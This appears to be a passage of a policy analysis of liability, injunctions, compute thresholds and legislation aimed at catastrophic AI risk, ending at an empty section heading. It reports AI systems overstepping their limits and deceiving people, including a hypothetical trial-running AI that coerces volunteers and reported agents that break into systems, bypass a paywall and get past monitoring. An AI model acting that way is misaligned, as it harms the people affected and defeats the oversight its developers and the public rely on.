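2. If an AI disaster is bad enough, nobody will be able to collect compensation, because the developer will be bankrupt or the courts will no longer exist.
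3. The developer can therefore ignore the worst outcomes when it decides how careful to be.
4. Some smaller accidents will come from the same failures that could have caused a disaster, and their victims can sue.
5. So courts should add punitive damages to the compensation in those smaller cases, large enough to reflect the disaster that the developer risked.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem, and some become ill. The developer can afford to compensate those patients. But the accident shows that the developer released a system whose goals it did not control, and a more capable system with the same fault might have killed far more people than this one harmed.

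In a simplified form, the right amount is:

punitive damages = expected harm that no one could compensate ÷ probability of the smaller accident

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the same model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller accident, a court should award $10 billion when that accident happens. Before releasing the model, the developer would then expect to pay $10 million, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise ignore.

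Weil would also impose strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI and require developers to carry insurance. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but he would allow them even when nobody at the company behaved that way.

The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to very large punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. If patients in a clinical trial suffered $20 million of harm, an award of $10 billion would be 500 times as much. The court has also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case, and a disaster that never happened has no victims. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by creating a penalty payable to the state.

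The calculation also depends on the probability of a disaster, which experts and developers put anywhere from a small fraction of 1% to more than 10%. If the jury's estimate is a hundred times too high, the award will be a hundred times too high as well. The method also works only if smaller accidents happen before a disaster, because a developer whose first serious accident is the disaster itself will never face such a lawsuit.

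### When no company could afford the damage

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Every AI developer would be judgment-proof after a large enough disaster. At $10 million a life, Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would cover compensation for 1,700 deaths. Compensation for three million deaths would cost $30 trillion, nearly as much as the United States produces in a year.

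Insurance helps with smaller accidents. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's mistakes will inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more if they are poor, which gives the developer a reason to improve them before an accident. But Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A law requiring developers to insure against one could amount to a ban on frontier AI, unless it capped the amount of cover they had to buy.

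The law could also require other developers to pay part of the remaining damages if the company that caused a disaster ran out of money. American nuclear power works this way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute, and the total available is roughly $16 billion.

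Shared liability would give each AI company a reason to watch its rivals, which understand the technology better than most inspectors do. It would also raise far more money than one company could. But if five developers could pay $500 billion each, the total of $2.5 trillion would still cover only 250,000 deaths at $10 million per death. The American scheme for nuclear accidents has a similar limit. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion, which is more than ten times what the American scheme could pay.

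Under shared liability, a careful company might also object to paying for a reckless one that it has no power to stop. Competitors that try to restrain one another may break competition law. A September 2026 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (ABC 10 News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A statute creating shared liability would have to state what the companies could lawfully demand of each other.

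A company's inability to pay damages is also one of the better arguments for criminal liability. Shareholders of a bankrupt company lose no more than they invested, but its executives can still go to prison. Criminal liability has to apply before a catastrophe, because nobody could hold a trial after an extinction, and the threat of prison would add little deterrence for an executive who expected one. Making it a crime to skip a required safety test would deter executives while the harm could still be prevented.

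### Stopping a danger in advance

Compensation comes too late for anyone who dies, but courts can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, sometimes before any harm has occurred.

The usual basis is public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as its health or safety. The classic examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads, but some courts have extended the idea to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it considered nuisance law unsuitable for claims about the sale of a lawful product.

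The village of Wilsonville, Illinois, won a court order requiring a company to close a landfill and remove the toxic waste buried there. The landfill sat above an old coal mine, and experts testified that the ground might sink and that leaking chemicals could reach the groundwater or explode. The site had not yet injured anyone, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in 1981 because serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought a court should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is more severe. His view resembles the reasoning about recklessness in *People v. Hall*.

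Applied to AI, Justice Ryan's approach would help people who want an injunction, but it sets no minimum probability of harm. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear did not entitle them to sue. Physicists had studied the danger and found none. AI developers are in a weaker position, because many of their own experts think the danger is real.

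### The suit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofits are asking the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction of this kind. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the case on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

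The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not they affect competition. A plaintiff can use it to challenge a practice that breaks some other law, and a judge can prohibit conduct that a company has only proposed. A judge can also order the return of money but cannot award damages, and the nonprofits are not asking for compensation.

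According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, so that each version helps build a better one
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
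- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

The nonprofits' evidence begins with past accidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with July's break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents, which OpenAI did not discover for days. It also lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and cannot reliably control them.

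The complaint then quotes the defendants. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The complaint also cites Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's fear of "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper that mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

EconoTimes reports that the order the nonprofits want would bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their most capable one as of 12 November 2026. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Existing products could stay on the market.

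Spending is not one of the five practices, and the order would not limit it. The nonprofits' known argument that comes closest to spending is that competition pushes companies towards more capable AI. If they won, OpenAI could still buy chips to serve its customers. It would probably buy fewer, since it could no longer use them to train a better model, but that would be a side effect of the order rather than its purpose. The most ambitious lawsuit against the industry is therefore about the same conduct as the better criminal analogies.

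Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As of 13 November, no defendant in the case had filed an answer and no judge had ruled on anything.

### Who may sue

Many lawyers doubt that such a case can succeed, and Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported this scepticism even before the nonprofits sued. The first difficulty is standing, the requirement that a person who sues have a sufficient stake in the outcome.

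Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, failed at this stage. He asked a federal court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. His claims included public nuisance and defective design. In U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge dismissed the case for three reasons:

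1. The harms were too speculative. Hunt said that AI could disrupt jobs, tourism and democracy, but a federal court requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen.
2. They were not personal to him. He faced the same risks as everyone else in Hawaii, and his expertise did not give him a special stake.
3. The order would not have solved the problem, because other companies with similar systems could have carried on in Hawaii.

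The second reason has an odd result when the danger is extinction, because the more people a risk threatens equally, the harder it is for any one of them to show a personal stake. Judges defend the rule because it keeps them out of general political disputes. In an earlier case about AI's risks to humanity, *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

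The third reason is that rivals may replace whatever one company gives up, which is also a problem for the causal claim about spending. Hunt replied that a court can act against a major contributor to a problem even if others remain. He cited a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government over greenhouse gases. The judge said that case was different because Congress had specifically authorised that kind of challenge. A legislature could likewise authorise people to sue AI developers.

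The nonprofits have avoided some of these problems. They sued five developer groups at once in a state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they also claim a loss of their own, saying they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models.

That claim matters because California voters changed the Unfair Competition Law in 2004 to require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time responding to a practice that threatens its mission, not counting time spent on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits therefore have a reasonable chance of getting past the point where Hunt failed. The companies will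 probably reply that some of these groups campaign about AI anyway, so they have not diverted any staff time.

### Whether a judge could decide the case

Even if the nonprofits have standing, they have to prove that the danger justifies a freeze. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. He objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. People do not fully understand medicines or financial markets either, but they manage the risks by testing and monitoring. This is a fair criticism of the general argument, though it is less convincing about agents that got past the monitoring.

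The companies will also be able to argue that the requested order goes further than the evidence supports. The proven incidents are mostly intrusions into computer systems, and a judge could deal with those by ordering better containment. A ban on all more capable models makes sense mainly as protection against a much greater disaster, for which the evidence is largely forecasts and warnings. The judge could therefore accept everything the nonprofits say about July and still issue a much narrower order than they want.

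An injunction against "more capable" models would also have to define that term clearly, because companies that disobey an injunction risk punishment for contempt. A new model might be better at mathematics, worse at writing and no different at hacking. A cheaper model might match the old one on every test but run ten times as fast. The judge would have to choose a measure, perhaps a set of tests, and then supervise the companies as their methods changed. Hardly any courts have the staff for this, though they could appoint experts to help.

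California judges may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy. For this reason, an appeals court refused in 2001 to decide how health insurers should share financial risk with doctors. Questions about the future of frontier AI are at least as complex. In Hunt's case, OpenAI argued that such questions belong to the elected branches, but the judge did not need to decide the point.

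The nonprofits answer that nobody else has decided either. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, and they point out in the complaint that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as inevitable. But a judge is no better informed because Congress has not acted. An order from a San Francisco court would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the court cannot negotiate with them.

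### State suits over harm already done

Attorneys general, who sue on behalf of the public, have an easier task because they can point to people who have already been harmed. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm, and addicted young users. The state's criminal investigation into the university shooting is separate. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

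These cases use familiar law on deceptive or harmful products, and they could succeed even if nobody proved that AI might cause a catastrophe. But some of the orders the states want go further. According to Claims Journal, Florida asked in September for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. The eight states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

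OpenAI says it is willing to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That position clearly serves its interests, since a court order against OpenAI alone would help its competitors. But the same objection defeated Hunt, and it is a good reason to prefer a general statute. Florida is asking for less than the nonprofits' freeze, because OpenAI could keep building more capable models if outsiders checked its work. A judge who doubted that a court should halt a technology might still order an inspection.

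## Rules that begin above a set level of spending or compute

A legislature can attach duties to heavy spending without treating the spending as wrong. An American bank with more than $250 billion in assets must undergo regular stress tests, which estimate whether it would survive a severe recession. Regulators watch such a bank more closely because its failure would hurt many people, not because it did wrong by growing so large. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could buy as much compute as it could afford, and it would break the law only if it neglected the duties that applied above a set level, such as publishing its safety plans, reporting accidents or letting outsiders test its models.

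Rules that begin above a set level of spending or compute are the mildest policy that the claim about spending could support. They can be justified even if spending causes no danger, because it is a rough guide to which companies deserve attention. The difficulty is choosing what to measure.

### Dollars, FLOP and revenue

| Law | What triggers the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
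| California's SB 1047 | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | The same, plus more than $100 million spent in total on training such models | Replaced by the amended version |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
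| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties in force since August 2025 |

The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had used the number in their own bills. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models above that size to write safety plans, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models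 after GPT-4. They point out that no research has identified models of that size as especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

Critics of SB 1047 objected that computing keeps getting cheaper, so the bill would eventually cover many ordinary models. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, responded by adding the $100 million test, and a model had to meet both conditions. At the $2 rental rate used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so the two tests now cover nearly the same models. If the price of computing halved, the same training run would cost $70 million and be exempt, and a model would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to be covered. The compute needed to reach a fixed dollar threshold therefore rises as computing gets cheaper. That spares small companies, but it also exempts models as powerful as those the law covered a few years before.

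When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said its focus on the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That same month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

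New York's legislature tried to close part of this gap in June 2025. Its first version of the RAISE Act also covered a model trained on a frontier model's answers, if the training cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's new law, SB 53.

SB 53 dropped the training-cost threshold and added one based on revenue. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, a deadline the California Senate announced while SB 53 was still a bill. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework and follow it. Revenue is hard to dispute because it appears in a company's accounts, and the threshold protects start-ups, whose supporters had fought SB 1047. Illinois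 has since become the third state with a law of this kind, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Revenue is a worse guide to danger than spending. By April 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. A company like that could train a very large model with investors' money and avoid California's heavier duties until its revenue reached the state's threshold.

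The EU's threshold is ten times lower, about $14 million of computing at the same rental rate. It is also more flexible. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model capable enough. This lets officials correct misclassifications in both directions, but it also leads to more argument over individual models. Developers of designated models have to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

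### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer. Ball is a policy writer who later worked in the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published their proposal in July 2025. The proposal's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. A legislature could choose a different amount, count only compute, or combine the spending test with a FLOP test.

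Part of their case is that FLOP are hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training examples for the next, restart a failed training run from a saved copy, or try a technique that doesn't work. Legislators have to decide which of these operations count, and two states may decide differently. The EU, for example, counts the operations used to generate training data. Counting would be harder still for a model that kept learning after its release, because its training would have no obvious end.

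The better argument is that many dangers do not come from the properties of any single model. A thief might steal a training method, a hostile employee might sabotage the monitoring system, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a risky release. Two models can also be more dangerous together. For example, a developer might have a very capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. A rule based on each model's properties could miss the danger of connecting the two.

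Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if internal controls fail. Medicines, by contrast, seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one at a time. AI developers constantly adjust their models, which makes it hard to say when one counts as new. A company covered by an entity-based law could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, and report major decisions when it made them.

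A law could also base duties on the danger itself, for example by imposing them on anyone whose model shows a tendency to deceive its developers. A developer could then avoid those duties by not looking for the tendency. A spending threshold doesn't create this incentive, because a company owes the same duties whatever its tests find.

The lightest rules would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities and how it tests for danger. A developer might also have to write a plan for managing risks, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors before a risky decision. The heaviest rules would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspections. Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse some form of transparency and leave the rest open.

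They answer two objections. The first is that a developer might split its research among several companies so that none spent $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Their answer to the second objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models, is weaker. They concede that an entity-based law would not be enough in that case, though they think it would still be needed for the most advanced developers. They have no good solution for everyone else, and worry that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

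If safety research counts towards the $1 billion threshold, a company that has spent $990 million has an incentive to cut that research to avoid the duties. This hardly matters for Anthropic or OpenAI, which are far above the threshold, but a legislature could easily remove the incentive by leaving safety research out of the total.

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) turns the idea into a draft federal statute. Its spending threshold is $1 billion over 36 months, which averages about $333 million a year, so it would reach smaller companies than the Carnegie sample. It counts the spending of affiliates, including any company that holds 25% of the votes. A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework that includes criteria for stopping a training run.

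The draft relies on ordinary accounting, which makes it easy to administer but slow to take effect. A purchase commitment would not count until the supplier delivered something, so Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments would matter less than its past research spending. A newly covered developer would have to publish its framework within 120 days after the spending first appeared in audited accounts. A fast-growing company could train and release a model before that deadline.

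The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, sets thresholds for compute, revenue and AI development spending. The July 2026 version gives basic duties to anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "large" developer, which also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also let a licensed private organisation with access to unredacted records assess its safety continuously.

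### Three invented companies

Alder is a large AI lab. Training its newest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $700 million. Alder earns $20 billion a year and has spent $25 billion on AI research over three years, $15 billion of it in the past year. It rents nearly all its chips, so its capital expenditure is only $500 million.

Birch is a small lab with excellent methods. It trained a model almost as good as Alder's with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $55 million. The lab earns $30 million a year and has spent $400 million on research over three years.

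Cedar is a cloud company that spends $100 billion a year on data centres and earns $150 billion. It mostly runs other companies' models for customers. It has trained only one model of its own, which took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $3 million. It spends $100 million a year on AI research.

| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
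| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, main duties | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Carnegie sample | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), top tier | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Hypothetical: $1 billion a year on any compute | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Hypothetical: $10 billion a year of capital expenditure | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

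The last trigger is closest to the original complaint about the industry's spending, and it gives the worst results. It would require Cedar to write safety plans for frontier models it does not build, and it would exempt Alder, which builds them.

Only the EU's rule applies to Birch. If Birch had trained its model on another model's answers, the model would have counted as a frontier model under New York's clause on that method. Birch would still have been exempt because it had not spent $100 million in total on training such models.

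The Carnegie trigger covers the same company as most of the others, but its advantage is that the law can reach more of Alder's work. If Alder also used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a small model that is very good at breaking into computers, a duty that applies to everything Alder develops would cover that model, while one limited to models above 10²⁶ FLOP would not.

Cedar shows why a legislature might still want a FLOP test. If Cedar copied Alder's training run, the extra $700 million would raise its research spending to $800 million, still below $1 billion, but SB 53 would apply as soon as the training started. A law that covered any company meeting either test would cover Cedar in time, and a spending test alone might not.

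### Publishing compute spending every day

A more ambitious disclosure proposal, from the online debate about AI safety, would require every lab to publish an audited figure, roughly daily, for its total spending on compute, split between training and inference. Executives who falsified the figure could face prison. The proposal is based on the idea that the first lab to build an AI system as capable as people would secretly use all the compute it could get to extend its lead. Its spending would jump, and rivals and the public would notice and could raise the alarm. Spending is also easier to define than risk, and the figure would include chips rented through intermediaries.

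A jump in compute use would not necessarily raise a company's spending, however. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for its clusters, or about $41 million a day, whether the chips are serving customers, training a new model or sitting idle. Much the same is true of a company that owns its chips, because it paid most of the cost when it bought them. If Anthropic moved half of the SpaceX capacity from customers to a secret project, its total spending would stay the same. Only the breakdown by purpose would change, and Anthropic itself would prepare that.

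A dishonest lab could also report its research as product use, since an agent that designs the next model uses inference just as a customer's chatbot does. It could have an affiliate or a friendly cloud provider run the work. Honest labs would cause false alarms, because a popular new product would also produce a surge in compute use.

Auditors would learn more from chip-hours than from dollars, especially if the data centre reported them separately and split them between outside customers and the company's own projects. That would make the scheme more like a chip registry. Publishing even accurate figures might backfire, because a rival that saw a surge could speed up its own work. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid this, but the public would then have to trust the regulator to act.

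### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day they introduced it. That version let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding danger again. The penalty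 for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation. At that maximum, a single violation lasting a month would bring a penalty of $300 million, about 5% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers for an average month of the coming year.

Officials would have had 180 days to write the main rules. They could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training methods improved enough for a company like Birch to build something dangerous, Congress might have to pass another law before the government could use the emergency power against that company.

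Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined her. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. They consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

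Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a law for frontier models but gives no threshold in FLOP or dollars. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

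The draft also comes closest to regulating compute itself. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is the most obvious input, so officials could turn a reporting threshold into a limit on compute.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would double five times in 18 months, and models would be handling tasks 32 times as long when inspections began.

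### Access before release

The federal government already examines some models before their public release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to require licences. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise it.

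A developer that refuses a voluntary request now knows what the government may do. But in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026), so outsiders can't check how officials choose which models to examine or whether they treat companies alike. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

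Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak. SpaceX's AI unit, then called xAI, invoked it in December 2025 when it sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company also argues that the law is too vague and destroys the value of its trade secrets.

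The outcome of SpaceXAI's lawsuit against California's frontier AI law depends largely on how strictly judges examine the law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SpaceXAI wants "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive, while California wants a more lenient test for disclosure requirements. The trial court chose a standard between the two and refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. A broad ruling for the company could endanger the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group opposing the suit, expects the courts to favour California, but even the intermediate standard would make it easier for companies to challenge such laws.

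A requirement to disclose compute is easier to defend in court than most of the alternatives. The number of FLOP in a training run is a fact, and since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) courts have generally been more lenient when a law makes businesses state uncontroversial facts about what they sell. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their products might harm children, partly because it made them give opinions on a disputed subject. A requirement that developers publish their views on catastrophic risk would tell the public more about danger than a FLOP count would, but it is open to a similar challenge.

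Licensing is riskier for the government because it restricts a model before anyone has used it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If judges extended that protection to trained models or their answers, they might treat a licensing requirement as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts rarely allow. The government's best reply is that it wants to stop a system from hacking into hospitals, regardless of the ideas it might express.

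*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, required licensing officials to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and let a court review the decision promptly. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act have similar safeguards. They expire, the developer can demand a hearing where the Secretary must justify the order, and a federal court can review it. These safeguards also help satisfy the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes something valuable.

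A threshold based on compute might face a First Amendment challenge, even though buying chips is not speech. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), partly because it singled out a few publishers. An AI developer could argue that a compute threshold likewise singles out a few companies. The comparison is weak if the law addresses physical danger and the threshold is related to that danger, but it would be stronger if legislators chose the number to punish particular companies for what their chatbots say.

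In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides questions of great economic and political importance. The present federal scheme relies on export law, which lets the Commerce Department control what leaves the country, but a company could argue that Congress never meant the department to decide which AI models Americans may use. The MONITOR Act would give officials that permission explicitly, so a court could no longer reject licensing on this ground.

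## Limits, taxes and public control over the spending

A licence controls how a company uses its chips but not how many it buys. Under stronger proposals, governments could cap computing power, tax it, reserve part of it for safety research, block new data centres or take computing into public ownership. Caps and taxes would do little good unless the spending contributes to the danger rather than merely accompanying it. They could be justified even if the spending is not wrong.

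### Caps on compute

A cap can apply to a single training run or to all of a company's computing. A cap on training runs limits new models without affecting existing products. A cap on all computing also covers reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning, but it restricts harmless services too.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Soares runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them at a monitored site.

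At the $2 rental rate, the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, a hundredth of the cost of a training run at California's threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

Scher and colleagues defend this low limit by arguing that a limit set too high could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument for their limit of eight chips, and the same objection applies to both.

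The treaty also has to deal with better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years, without breaking the limit. They would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI, while allowing work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that governments may also want to prohibit research that would make cheating easier, such as work on training one model across many scattered sites.

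Restricting research is the plan's most serious drawback, and its supporters admit that it is normally a bad idea. They think it is feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That argument was more convincing in 2025. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. A small group with a good model may soon be able to do work that used to take many specialists. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and warned that governments would then have to control inference as well as training.

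### How inspectors would check

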